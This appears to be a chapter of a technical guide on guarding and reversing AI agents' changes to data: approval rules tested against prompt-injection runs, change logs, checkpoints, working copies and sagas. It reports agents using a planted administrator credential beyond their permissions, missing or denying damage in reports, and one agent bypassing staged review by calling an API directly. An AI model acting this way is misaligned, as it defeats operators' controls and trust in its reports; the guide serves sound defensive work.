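A rule can also hold a call for approval instead of refusing it. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often different rules would hold a call by applying them to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from τ²-bench and from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Of the runs, 1,209 were benign and 949 contained planted instructions.

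The simplest rule allows every read and stops every write. Waghmare and Sufi compared it with a rule that stops only high-severity actions and with their own session guard. The guard asks about any action that their reversibility classes rate R2 (compensable) or higher. Once the agent has read any data in a session, the guard also treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

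The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these Waghmare and Sufi could link it to a particular action.

| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval requests in benign runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Stop every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard stopped 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, but it also led to 9 more requests in benign runs. When Waghmare and Sufi had the guard treat web visits as ordinary reads, it stopped the same number of attack actions as the rule. Fetching a page looks like reading, but it sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the page's address can carry private data. All 11 cases came from simulated work in the messaging program Slack, so they are evidence about leaks in one setting, not about accidental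 deletions.

The replay counts approval requests but can't show how users would answer them. Under the guard, only 119 of the 770 benign runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. If users refused dangerous requests as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would stop about 4 of the 29 attack actions. This estimate is rough because the commands and the people would differ, but it shows how much the guard's result depends on someone reading the requests. A real refusal would also change what the agent did next, which a recording can't show.

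Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether backups could reduce the number of prompts. They let the agent add text to a private file without asking if the system had first saved a copy. Of the 59 such additions in the recordings, 15 met the conditions, and the saved copy restored the file exactly each time. Allowing these additions removed 14 stops from the attacked runs but only one from the benign runs. The guard still stopped all 29 attack actions.

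The imbalance probably comes from the way the benchmark repeats its tasks, not from backups mainly helping attackers. AgentDojo's office tasks account for 560 attacked runs and 40 benign ones, the same 14-to-1 ratio. The 14 stops may well all involve the same harmless edit, repeated under different attacks.

The exception removed only one of the 1,904 prompts for ordinary users. Customer service agents rarely edit files, so the exception seldom applied in these recordings. It could remove many more prompts for a coding agent, which edits files often, as long as each saved copy is good enough to reverse the change.

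## Logging changes so that each one can be reversed

An operator who lets an agent change data without asking each time needs a copy of whatever each change replaces. A change log, also called a diff log, records the values before and after every change, so that someone can later reverse one change and leave the others alone. Returning a whole environment to a checkpoint also reverses everything that other people have done since.

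### From a saved value to an inverse

Database engineers call the saved copy of a record, as it was just before a change, its before-image. If an agent asks to change Ana Ruiz's phone number, the logging works like this:

1. The logging software copies the current row into the log as the before-image.
2. It confirms that the copy has reached the disk. If it can't, the change doesn't run.
3. The database makes the change.
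4. The logging software records the new row, the after-image.
5. From the two images, a program can derive the inverse, which is the command that undoes the change.

The order matters if the power fails partway through. A failure just after step 2 leaves a harmless entry for a change that never happened. If the software made the change before saving the old row, a failure between the two would lose the old number for good. Databases follow the same order for their own recovery. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes undo logs, which a database writes before it modifies the data, and *Mnemosyne* (2026) names ARIES, published in 1992, as the standard design for such write-ahead logging.

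Each kind of change has its own inverse:

| Change | Inverse |
| --- | --- |
| INSERT | Delete the new row |
| UPDATE | Write the old value back |
| DELETE | Insert the whole old row again under the same identifier |

The database MariaDB has a feature that works this way. According to its *Flashback* documentation, the feature reads the database's own log, turns each INSERT into a DELETE and each DELETE into an INSERT, and swaps the before and after images of each UPDATE. If an agent changed the same row several times, the changes have to be reversed starting with the most recent.

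A database can usually undo a change on its own, but only until it commits the change, which makes it final. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments, a tool for the SQLite database committed each update before returning a result, so the ROLLBACK command that followed could not undo anything.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested this more widely. They scripted 22 typical mistakes and ran the ones that applied on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, without using a model. With no preparation, none of the four databases could undo a committed mistake. On PostgreSQL, 17 of 21 mistakes permanently destroyed rows that the researchers had marked as protected. After they set up the minimum backup that each vendor documents, all four databases recovered every protected row. But nobody had made other changes between the backup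 and the mistake, so the test doesn't show how a restore would affect work done after the backup.

### What an entry holds

One of the booking company's three wrong pairs is the father and son who share a name and email address. The agent archived the father's row, 2210, as a duplicate of the son's row, 6384. The son's row had no phone number, so the agent also copied the father's number into it. The log entry for that number might look like this:

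| Field | Example | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | 90411 | Identifies this change |
| Who | `agent_job_881` | Shows which login made the change |
| Task | Remove duplicate customers | Finds every change made for the same request |
| Object | `customers`, row 6384, `phone` | Shows where to apply the inverse |
| Old value | Empty | Supplies the value to write back |
| New value | 555-0199 | Shows whether anyone has changed it since |
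| Time | 1 December 2026, 10:14:05 | Places the change among other events |
| Previous entry for this row | 71202 | Makes the row's history easy to follow |

An audit log often omits the value that a change replaced. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. A log with all of these would show that the agent set the son's number to 555-0199, but it might not include the number that was there before. The sample entry in the documentation for AgentFS, a file system for agents from the database company Turso, might also lack the old value, since it holds a tool's name, timing, parameters and result. AgentFS has a separate command for viewing changes to files.

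Even an audit log that stores data may omit the old values needed to reverse a change. The sample audit triggers in PostgreSQL's manual record the operation, the time, the user and the row, but for an UPDATE they save only the new row. Someone could find the old values in the previous entry for the same row, if there is one. If the booking company switched on such a log today, the log would not contain the old values for the first change to any of the 10,000 existing customers. An administrator can fix this by having the trigger save the old row as well.

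### Ways to produce the log

| Method | Old values | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Yes, if the trigger saves them | Emptying or dropping a whole table |
| Values returned by the UPDATE | Yes | Changes made through other programs |
| History table | Yes | Who made the change, unless a column stores it |
| Transaction log | Only with full row images | Often the task behind the change |
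| Git | Yes, for committed files | Uncommitted work and outside databases |
| Agent's own file log | Yes | Changes made by shell commands |

A trigger is a small program that the database runs whenever a table changes. It can log changes made by every program that uses the table, including programs the agent's developers never thought of. The change and its log entry belong to the same transaction, a group of operations that the database completes together or not at all, so the software doesn't need a separate step to confirm that the entry was saved.

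PostgreSQL doesn't run these row-by-row triggers when someone empties a table with TRUNCATE. This is one reason the permissions are split. The role `agent_edit` can't truncate or drop the customer table, so the trigger can log every change the role is able to make there.

A tool server can also do the logging itself. PostgreSQL (2025) added the ability to return both the old and the new row from a single UPDATE command, which Leach demonstrates in *Postgres 18*. The server can save both rows to the log within the same command. Reading the old row with a separate query would be less reliable, because someone else might edit the row before the update.

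Microsoft's databases can save the old version of a row to a history table every time the row changes. Microsoft's *Temporal table usage scenarios* recommends this for tracking what changed and when. In February, Microsoft (2026) called the feature "especially valuable when exposing a database to an AI agent" through MCP. The feature needs no triggers or custom code, but recording who made each change requires an extra column.

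The database's own transaction log seems to be the source that takes the least extra work, because the database already writes it, but it may need to be configured to keep whole old rows. PostgreSQL's *Logical Decoding Concepts* describes how to turn that log into a readable list of row changes. AWS's *Avoiding performance issues with REPLICA IDENTITY FULL in RDS for PostgreSQL* explains that PostgreSQL by default logs only the key columns of an old row. After a deletion, the list would show that customer 4127 is gone but not that the customer's name was Ana Ruiz. An administrator can have PostgreSQL log whole old rows instead. MariaDB's Flashback also depends on full row images, and it can't reverse DROP, TRUNCATE or changes to a table's structure made with ALTER.

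Git is the usual choice for logging changes to files. Some coding agents also keep their own log of changes between commits. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one such agent, OpenDev. For each file operation, OpenDev records the type, path, time, identifier and the file's earlier content, so the user can undo the operation with one command. The log covers only operations that go through the agent's file tools, so it doesn't include files the agent deletes with a shell command. OpenDev also takes Git snapshots, which can capture some of these changes.

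Neither kind of file history normally covers a database stored elsewhere on the machine. *Returning to Development States* (2026) tested this with a repair job that depended on an SQLite database outside the project. The researchers stopped an agent partway through, then started new agents from what they had saved. None of the 5 agents that started from the saved code changes finished the job, while 4 of the 5 that started from a snapshot of the whole machine did. On a separate task involving only files, agents that restarted from a Git diff or replayed commands succeeded every time.

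### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says that most agents log to a simple JSON file that a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends letting only the software running the agent write to the log, and using storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

An agent can also destroy a log when there is no attacker and it isn't trying to hide anything. In a second experiment, Kaya and colleagues gave small models real tasks on nine databases. With the databases as installed, 392 trials ended in permanent loss of protected rows. In 215 of these, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, stored next to the original. In most of those 215 trials, the agent was following an instruction to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list left out the backup. An agent with permission to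 tidy up a database could easily delete a table called `change_log` for the same reason.

In PostgreSQL, the booking company can give the log table to a separate owner and grant the agent no rights on it. The trigger still has to write to the table while the agent is connected, so its function needs to be marked SECURITY DEFINER, like `archive_customer`. The trigger function is safer than `archive_customer` because PostgreSQL refuses to run a trigger function that someone calls directly. PostgreSQL's sample triggers record the user as `current_user`, which is the function's owner inside a SECURITY DEFINER function, so every entry would name the same account. Recording `session_user` instead gives the agent's login.

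These permissions fail if the agent gets hold of an administrator's credential, since an administrator can switch off the trigger and empty the log. Kaya and colleagues planted such a credential in a table to test restricted agents. The agent saw the credential in a tool result in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a requested change that its own account couldn't make. The company should therefore copy new log entries to a machine whose credentials the agent can't reach.

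Some systems protect their logs with a hash chain. Each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later code. This detects changes to existing entries, but not events that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

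Crashes are another reason to keep the log outside the agent's process. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) tested DeepSeek Harness, which runs an agent and keeps its recovery records in the same process. The harness lost every session in which the researchers caused a fault.

The agent's final report can't replace the log either. Of 739 trials in which Kaya and colleagues' agents did damage, at least 149 (20%) ended without a usable account of it. In 123 of these, the agent wrote no report, almost always because it had reached its limit of 15 turns. In at least 26 of the other 616 trials, the agent missed or denied the change in its report. Larger models with more turns might well do better, but it would still be sensible to follow Kaya and colleagues' advice to "diff the state", meaning to compare the data before and after.

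### Storage and private data

For a small table, a change log takes up very little space. If a customer's row is 500 bytes, an entry with the row's before and after images is about a kilobyte. The command that blanked every phone number would add 10,000 entries, or around 10 megabytes.

The overhead matters more for large or busy tables. According to AWS, logging whole old rows in PostgreSQL roughly doubles the size of each update's log record. The increase can be much larger if the row contains long values, because PostgreSQL logs them even when the update didn't change them. Microsoft's *Manage retention of historical data in system-versioned temporal tables* warns that a growing history table takes up storage and slows queries on past data, and advises companies to decide how long to keep it.

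The retention period also limits how late anyone can undo a mistake. The booking company might not learn of its wrong merges until a customer calls about a trip six months later, when a 30-day log would no longer include them. OpenDev instead limits its working undo list to the last 50 operations, so an agent that edits 60 files in one run pushes the first 10 edits off the list before the user has looked at any of them. OpenDev's developers write that users rarely need to go back that far.

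A log also copies private data. It keeps every old phone number and may still hold a customer's details after the company has purged that customer's row, so a purge has to cover the log too. Logging a settings file copies any token in it, so an agent that can read the log could find the token there. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* therefore recommends logging selectively and controlling who can read the log. At the booking company, undoing a merge is an employee's job, so `agent_edit` should have no permission to read the log.

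### Reversing one wrong merge

The father calls in to ask why his account has disappeared. An employee searches the log for the job and finds three entries for this pair. The agent had copied the phone number to the son's row, added the pair to `merges` and archived the father's row. From these entries, a program produces the inverses, newest first:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE customers SET archived_at = NULL
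  WHERE id = 2210 AND archived_at = '2026-12-01 10:14:07';
DELETE FROM merges
  WHERE duplicate_id = 2210 AND kept_id = 6384;
UPDATE customers SET phone = NULL
  WHERE id = 6384 AND phone = '555-0199';
COMMIT;
```

PostgreSQL reports one changed row for each command. The father's row is active again, the booking software shows his bookings under his own name, and the son's phone number is empty, as it was before the job. The other 39 merges stay in place. The trigger logs the reversal too, so someone can undo it if the employee has picked the wrong pair. The agent couldn't have reversed the merge itself, because `agent_edit` can add pairs to `merges` but can't delete them.

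Each UPDATE ends with a condition that the row still holds the agent's value. Suppose the son had called a week earlier and a colleague had entered his real number, 555-0107. The last command would then match no rows, report zero changes and leave the new number in place. Without the condition, it would blank that number. The employee can still commit the other two changes, because restoring the father's account doesn't depend on the son's phone number.

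If the agent blanked the phone number, the condition for undoing the change has to be `phone IS NULL`. In SQL, `phone = NULL` is never true, even for a row with no phone number. An undo that used it to reverse the command that blanked every number would match none of the 10,000 rows, and each one would look like a conflict.

Comparing values can also miss that a colleague has confirmed the agent's value. If the son had told the colleague that he shares his father's phone, the colleague might have saved the form without changing anything. The number would still equal the agent's value, so the undo would erase a correct number. The log would still contain an entry for the colleague's save, because PostgreSQL runs the trigger for every update, including one that changes nothing. An undo program can prevent the error by looking for a newer entry for the same row and asking a person if it finds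 one.

Later work is harder to catch when it relies on the agent's change but doesn't touch the rows the agent changed. While the father's account was hidden, he might have phoned to book a trip, and the employee who took the call would have put the booking under the only active customer with his name. Reversing the merge leaves that booking with the son. All three inverses report success because none of them reads the bookings table. An employee has to check every booking made under row 6384 since the merge.

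*CoAgent* (2026) describes one way to find such dependencies when several agents work on the same live data. Each tool declares what it reads and writes. When one agent changes something that another has already read, the system notifies the second agent, which decides whether its plan still holds. If a write arrives out of order, the system reverses the writes that should have come after it, applies the late write and then repeats the others. All of this requires every change to go through a registered tool with an accurate declaration, so it doesn't cover a booking that an employee takes by phone.

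### Undo after someone else's edit

Waghmare and Sufi ran controlled experiments on undoing an agent's change when later edits may have been made. In the file experiments, an agent's tool edited a text, and in some tests a second writer then changed it. The researchers tried three ways to undo the agent's edit, including a simple method that restored the saved copy of the whole file and a guarded version that restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit.

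The remaining way was a three-way merge, which programmers use to combine two sets of changes to one text. To undo an edit, a merge program can compare the file as the agent left it with both the before-image and the current file. Where only one of them differs from the agent's version, the program uses the text from that one, and where both differ, it reports a conflict.

| Later edit | Whole file restored | Restored only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
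| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| In a separate paragraph | Later work erased | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work erased | Left for a person | Left for a person |

In all eight tests that included later work, restoring the whole file erased that work. In another 12 tests, the copy was unavailable, and the system held back the agent's edit every time. Each result was the same for all four versions of the text, which differed in their characters and line endings.

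The four versions are nearly the same test repeated four times, so the results show how each method behaves rather than how often it succeeds in practice. The later writer always finished before the undo began, so the tests didn't cover a save made during the undo. If someone saves the file between the guard's check and the restore, the restore may still erase their work. A single conditional UPDATE avoids this because the database does the check and the change together.

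A merge without a conflict can still be wrong. If a colleague adds a paragraph that refers to the agent's paragraph, a three-way merge removes the agent's paragraph but keeps the reference to it. Merging is still much better than restoring the whole file. *Git4Data* (2026) brings it to databases, with SQL commands that compare and merge two versions of a table. It detects conflicts by row, so it would presumably report a conflict for someone to resolve if the agent had changed a customer's phone number and a colleague had changed the same customer's email address. *GitOfThoughts* (2026) used Git's merge to combine notes from different agents. Git reported contradictory notes as conflicts, while joining the files kept both without warning.

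Waghmare and Sufi also tested six MCP tools for Git and SQLite in 16 situations, each with two sample texts. The draft registry names an undo for several of these tools, and a later change often made it unsafe:

| Agent's action | What happened next | Undo | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commits to Git | A contributor commits too | Go back one commit | Contributor's commit removed, agent's kept |
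| Creates an SQLite table | Someone adds a row | Drop the table | New row erased |
| Updates an SQLite row | Someone edits another row | Conditional reverse update | Old value restored, other edit kept |
| Updates an SQLite row | Someone edits the same row | Conditional reverse update | No change, later edit kept |

In the Git case, the undo removed another contributor's later commit from the history instead of the agent's, although the contributor's file stayed on disk. A guard prevented this by checking whether the agent's commit was still the newest and stopping the undo when it wasn't. Git also has a `revert` command, which reverses an older commit by adding a new one, but Waghmare and Sufi tested the reset recommended in the registry.

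The most worrying result came from dropping the SQLite table. After the undo, the database matched its starting state exactly, so a test that only compared the two states would have shown a perfect recovery. A good test of an undo also has to add legitimate work after the agent's change and check that this work survives the undo.

Several undo commands did not fully restore the earlier state, even when nothing had changed since the original action. One was the soft reset that lost Git's record of a merge in progress. Another dropped a new SQLite table with automatic numbering but left behind an empty table that SQLite uses for the numbers. In another case, a user had staged only some of a file's changes (marked them for the next commit). After the agent unstaged them, adding the file back staged all of its changes. Restoring the user's selection would have required a before-image of it.

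Waghmare and Sufi also ran browser experiments, in which recovering a draft depended on the kind of text box, what the page had saved and how they reopened the page. They typed the draft into a form, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's command for restoring closed tabs.

| What the page had saved | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, plain text box | Full draft | Full draft | Nothing |
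| Every edit, in local storage | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| The first edit only | Full draft | Full draft | First edit |
| Nothing, rich-text editor | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Waghmare and Sufi controlled Safari by a different method from the other two browsers, so the differences between columns may not come from the browsers. When they reopened each page by its address instead of restoring the tab, only the page that had saved every edit in local storage returned the full draft, in all three browsers. The page that had saved only the first edit returned just that edit. A before-image has the same weakness if the logging software takes it when the agent starts a task instead of just before each change, because restoring it also discards whatever the user did in between.

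## Rolling back a whole run: checkpoints, copies and compensation

A change log is a good way to reverse one wrong merge out of 40. But if the booking company finds that its agent matched customers by surname alone, it will want to undo the whole job at once. There are three ways to do that:

| Method | How it undoes the run | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint | Returns the whole environment to a saved state | Erases everyone else's later work too |
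| Copy | Discards the copy on which the agent worked | The original may change in the meantime |
| Compensation | Runs a repair for each step, latest step first | Some repairs are inexact, and some fail |

### Returning to a checkpoint

Suppose the company saves a checkpoint of its database at 10:00, the agent works until 10:20 and someone notices the problem at 15:00. Restoring the checkpoint reverses everything the agent did to the database, including changes that no log recorded, but it also erases five hours of bookings. Checkpoints therefore work best in an environment that only the agent uses, such as a sandbox with its own copy of a project's code.

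Even in a sandbox, restoring the files may not be enough. A running program keeps information in memory about files it has read, and that information is wrong once the files go back to an earlier state. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, describe a sandbox that saves files and running programs together:

1. The agent finishes an action and waits for the model's next reply, so no file is half-written.
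2. DeltaBox freezes the layer of files the agent has been writing to and puts an empty layer on top. Later edits go into the new layer.
3. It makes a frozen copy of the running process. The copy shares the original's memory, and the system duplicates a piece of memory only when one of them changes it.
4. To roll back, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches back to the old layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy.

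DeltaBox is fast because each step changes little. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of the files. A checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds, short enough to fit within the wait for the model's response, and a rollback took 1.86 milliseconds on average. E2B, a sandbox that saves a whole virtual machine, took about 1,072 milliseconds for a checkpoint and 425 for a rollback. Saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total running time on the older systems and 1% to 2% on DeltaBox.

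These tests used agents that try many solutions to one problem and backtrack constantly. An owner who restores data once a year will hardly notice whether it takes two milliseconds or a second. The owner still benefits if checkpoints are quick to save, because the system can then save one after every action, and a restore discards less good work.

DeltaBox doesn't save files outside the task's own folder, and it can't undo anything on another machine. Dong and colleagues write that undoing changes to a remote database requires help from the service that runs it. At PocketOS, even a perfect checkpoint of the developer's computer would not have restored the volume at Railway.

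### Agents that rewind their own work

Some systems let the agent decide to return to an earlier checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's workspace files and context (the text the model works from) before the model chooses each step. An agent that gets stuck can pick a checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and context, and adds the note.

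One test task involved FITS, a file format for astronomical images. The agent had to repair a software library, catalogue a set of images and leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged. The agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with valid images. What happened next depended on the agent's means of recovery:

- An agent that could only carry on made six new broken files, but their contents differed from the originals, so it failed.
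- An agent that could only start over got the original files back each time but lost its repairs to the library. It failed after 26 restarts.
- An agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before the catalogue step. It got the six files back, kept its repairs and completed the task.

Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, on which AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, where the rate rose by four tasks, from 78.7% to 83.1%. In a third test, they continued each of 50 failed runs in two ways from the same state. Agents rescued 30% of the runs when they could rewind, compared with 8% when they carried on.

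Zhuang and colleagues also switched off parts of AgentRewind one at a time:

| What a rewind restored or kept | Success on MettleBench |
| --- | --- |
| Files, context and a note | 87.8% |
| Files and a note, but not the context | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |
| Context and a note, but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring only the context was much worse than never rewinding. The agent lost its record of its recent changes, except for what it had put in the note, but the changes remained. Some products' undo features have the same gap. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChronoMem* that the session rewind in Google's Agent Development Kit doesn't restore data shared across an application or anything in outside systems. Their system can return an agent's long-term memory to an earlier version, but doesn't try to reverse what the agent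 did elsewhere.

The note can also cause trouble if it describes a state that no longer exists. An agent that reads "customer 2210 is archived" after a rollback may skip a step it needs to repeat. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore keep general lessons and the history of past attempts, but leave out claims about the current state. The agent in their system can request a rollback, but a reviewer, which is another call to the same model, decides whether to grant it. A selector looks for the latest checkpoint before the problem arose.

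On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, an ordinary agent using DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% of tasks. Adding rollback alone raised this to 69.4%, adding notes alone raised it to 70.5%, and adding both raised it to 76.8%. Across three benchmarks, the system beat the best competing method by an average of 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Finishing the task and protecting the data

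The scores for these systems count finished tasks, but an owner also wants to know whether the agent's mistakes caused any data loss. An agent can fail its task without losing any data, or complete it after losing data that no checkpoint covered.

MettleBench addresses the owner's question more directly than ScienceWorld does. Of its 640 requirements, 270 concern data integrity or the preservation of evidence, including the one about the six broken files. But a run succeeds only if it meets every requirement, so the success rate doesn't distinguish runs that lost data from runs that only left work unfinished.

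MettleBench also runs a program that checks each result an agent submits and describes the first requirement the result fails. Agents rarely get this kind of help at work. The booking company has no such program, and its agent believes it has removed 40 duplicates, so the agent has no reason to rewind.

To protect the company, someone other than the agent must be able to order a rollback, possibly weeks after the run, so the checkpoint must still exist then. DeltaBox saves space by deleting checkpoints that the agent's search can no longer return to. This makes sense during a search, but an owner who discovers a mistake later may need one of them.

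A rewind can even destroy data. AgentRewind reverses later edits and removes new files, so it would presumably remove a file that a colleague saved in the same folder during the run. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a user's report that the undo feature in Cursor, the programming tool in the PocketOS case, also reversed the work of unrelated agents.

### Working on a copy

An owner can avoid most of these problems by keeping the agent away from the original until someone has reviewed its work. For the duplicate customers, this could work as follows:

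1. The company copies the customer and booking tables and gives the agent a login that works only on the copy.
2. The agent merges 40 pairs.
3. A program compares the copy with its starting state and lists the differences.
4. An employee reviews the list and strikes out any merge that looks wrong.
5. Another program, whose credential the agent can't reach, applies the remaining changes to the live tables.

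If the agent has matched people by surname alone, the employee rejects the whole list, deletes the copy and has nothing to undo in the live database.

The review is useful only if the list gives the employee enough detail. Forty pairs of customer numbers would not be enough, but if the list showed each pair's bookings side by side, the employee might notice that the father and son once sat next to each other on a flight.

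Railway uses the same idea for changes to cloud systems. A user can add a service, change a setting or remove a database, but these staged changes take effect only when the user deploys them together. Before deploying, the user can review the differences and discard individual changes. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own agent stages every destructive operation for review.

The agent at PocketOS bypassed this protection by calling Railway's API directly. Staging protects the original only if the agent has no other way to change it. The copy also has to be cut off from other live services. If the booking company's copy still uses the real email system, a test run will send real messages to customers.

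The live table may change while the employee is reviewing the list. If Ana Ruiz updates her phone number during that time, replacing the table with the agent's copy would bring back her old number. The program in step 5 should therefore apply only the differences and skip any live row that has changed since the company made the copy, as a careful undo from a change log does.

### Compensating in reverse order

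Checkpoints and copies don't help much when a job involves several companies. A travel agent's software can't restore an airline's database or work on a private copy of it. It has to make a real booking and cancel it if something goes wrong later.

In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for jobs that are too long to run as one transaction. A saga divides the job into smaller transactions, each of which takes effect on its own and has a compensating transaction. If a smaller transaction fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for those already completed, starting with the most recent.

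Suppose a trip needs a flight (T₁), a hotel (T₂) and a train (T₃), and the train is full. The system books the flight and the hotel, fails to book the train, then cancels the hotel (C₂) and the flight (C₁). It cancels in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

Other people can see the intermediate states of a saga. While the system holds the last hotel room, another traveller may find the hotel full and book elsewhere, and cancelling the room won't bring that traveller back. A compensation can also fail, for example if the hotel refuses to cancel, and then a person has to sort out a half-reversed trip.

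GoEX, a research system from the University of California, Berkeley, applied a similar idea to language models in 2024. It let a user inspect the result of an action before deciding whether to keep it. Where possible, it paired each action with one that reversed it. Otherwise, it limited the damage by restricting what the action could reach.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses sagas to coordinate several agents. It records each operation, how to compensate for it and which other operations depend on it. If a flight is cancelled, the system can follow these dependencies to find the hotel and train bookings that no longer make sense. Chang and Geng report more consistent plans on exercises such as getting guests to a wedding. These exercises test whether a plan stays coherent when circumstances change, not how well compensation works with real airlines and hotels.

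### STRATUS and its undo agent

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a team of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Two of the agents detect and diagnose faults and can only read. A third makes repairs, and a fourth undoes repairs that make things worse:

1. The repair agent gets the exclusive right among the agents to change the system and records its current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands. STRATUS puts each change on a stack, along with the earlier state of the affected resource.
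3. STRATUS calculates how serious the fault is now.
4. If the fault is no worse than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent works down the stack from the newest change and restores each resource.

The measure of severity is

μ = w₁ × (alerts) + w₂ × (broken service commitments) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines)

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. In one example, the severity starts at 15. The agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again, and the severity climbs to 24 and then 30. The undo agent brings it back to 15, and the repair agent can try something else.

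Chen and colleagues prove that the severity never ends up higher than when the agents first detected the fault. The proof assumes that undoing a change restores the earlier state exactly. To make that assumption more realistic, STRATUS blocks any command that has no undo and moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. On two benchmarks, it solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents.

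The severity formula doesn't count lost data. If a full disk sets off an alert and the agent frees space by emptying a customer table, the alert disappears and the severity falls, so STRATUS would count the repair as a success. Only the ban on commands without an undo guards against this deletion, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions and that it remains difficult to exactly undo changes to an application's own data and to outside services.

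There is little evidence from live systems for any of these methods. *STRATUS* reports benchmark results, and the survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) finds only one production study of agent applications other than agents that operate clouds.

### How far back to go

A user may also change the request while the agent is working. Suppose an agent planning an indoor dinner has researched venues, drafted a budget and emailed a proposal when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue instead. Starting again would waste the research, but carrying on would leave people with the wrong proposal.

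Zhai and colleagues propose an earliest-conflict rule. The agent finds the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, which here is the email. It returns to the point just before that action, compensates for everything after that point and makes a new plan from there. Under three assumptions, no other point is better:

- Earlier work still fits the new request if all its compensable and irreversible actions do.
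- Going back further never makes compensation cheaper.
- Going back further never wastes less work.

Given the first assumption, the agent has to roll back to a point before the conflicting action, because otherwise the conflict would remain. Rolling back further than necessary can't save anything under the other two assumptions.

The first assumption is the weakest. Suppose the agent has already archived three corporate customers when the manager asks it to leave corporate customers alone. Archiving is reversible, so the rule excludes these actions from the conflict check. The three customers stay archived unless the agent happens to restore them under its new plan.

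The published algorithm also undoes steps from earliest to latest, unlike a saga. If an agent changed a phone number from 555-0101 to 555-0102 and then to 555-0103, undoing the first change would restore 555-0101, but undoing the second would then write back 555-0102, leaving the record with the wrong number.

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule in the simulated-tool experiment they also used for the reversibility ratio. They ran each of seven methods 144 times, for a total of 1,008 runs.

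| Response to the changed request | Average score (1 to 5) | Wasted steps per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Return to a checkpoint saved every five steps | 2.96 | 3.35 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |

The difference in score between the rule and a full restart could be due to chance, but the restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the rule. The rule saved completed work but used about 17% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the restart.

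The ratio of 14.6 depends heavily on the timing of the new request. The request always arrived right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so the rule usually had to discard only one step. In a separate test with a scripted stand-in for the model, some requests arrived after the agent had taken all such actions. For those requests, the rule wasted 2.10 steps and a restart wasted 7.67, a ratio of about 3.7.

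### Restored agents that repeat payments

The most serious problem with restoring an agent to a checkpoint is that it doesn't undo the agent's effects on the outside world. If the booking company's agent has emailed 40 customers about their merged accounts, restoring a checkpoint doesn't recall the emails. It may also erase the agent's record of sending them, in which case the agent sends them again.

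Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank. An agent running the model Qwen3-32B in Claude Code made a payment and then went back to a checkpoint from just before it. The agent paid again in all 10 trials, but never paid twice in 10 trials without a restore.

The bank guarded against duplicate payments by ignoring any request whose reference number it had already received. This works when an ordinary program resends a saved request, but the restored agent wrote a new request with a new number, so the bank treated it as a new payment. A tool server could prevent this particular error by deriving the reference number from the invoice instead of having the model generate one.

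Restoring an agent can also bring back an approval it has already used. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, an agent used a single-use approval and was then restored to the moment before it had done so. A server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both trials, while a server that kept a list of used approvals refused it. A service that carries out destructive actions should keep such a list, and each approval should name the exact data it covers.

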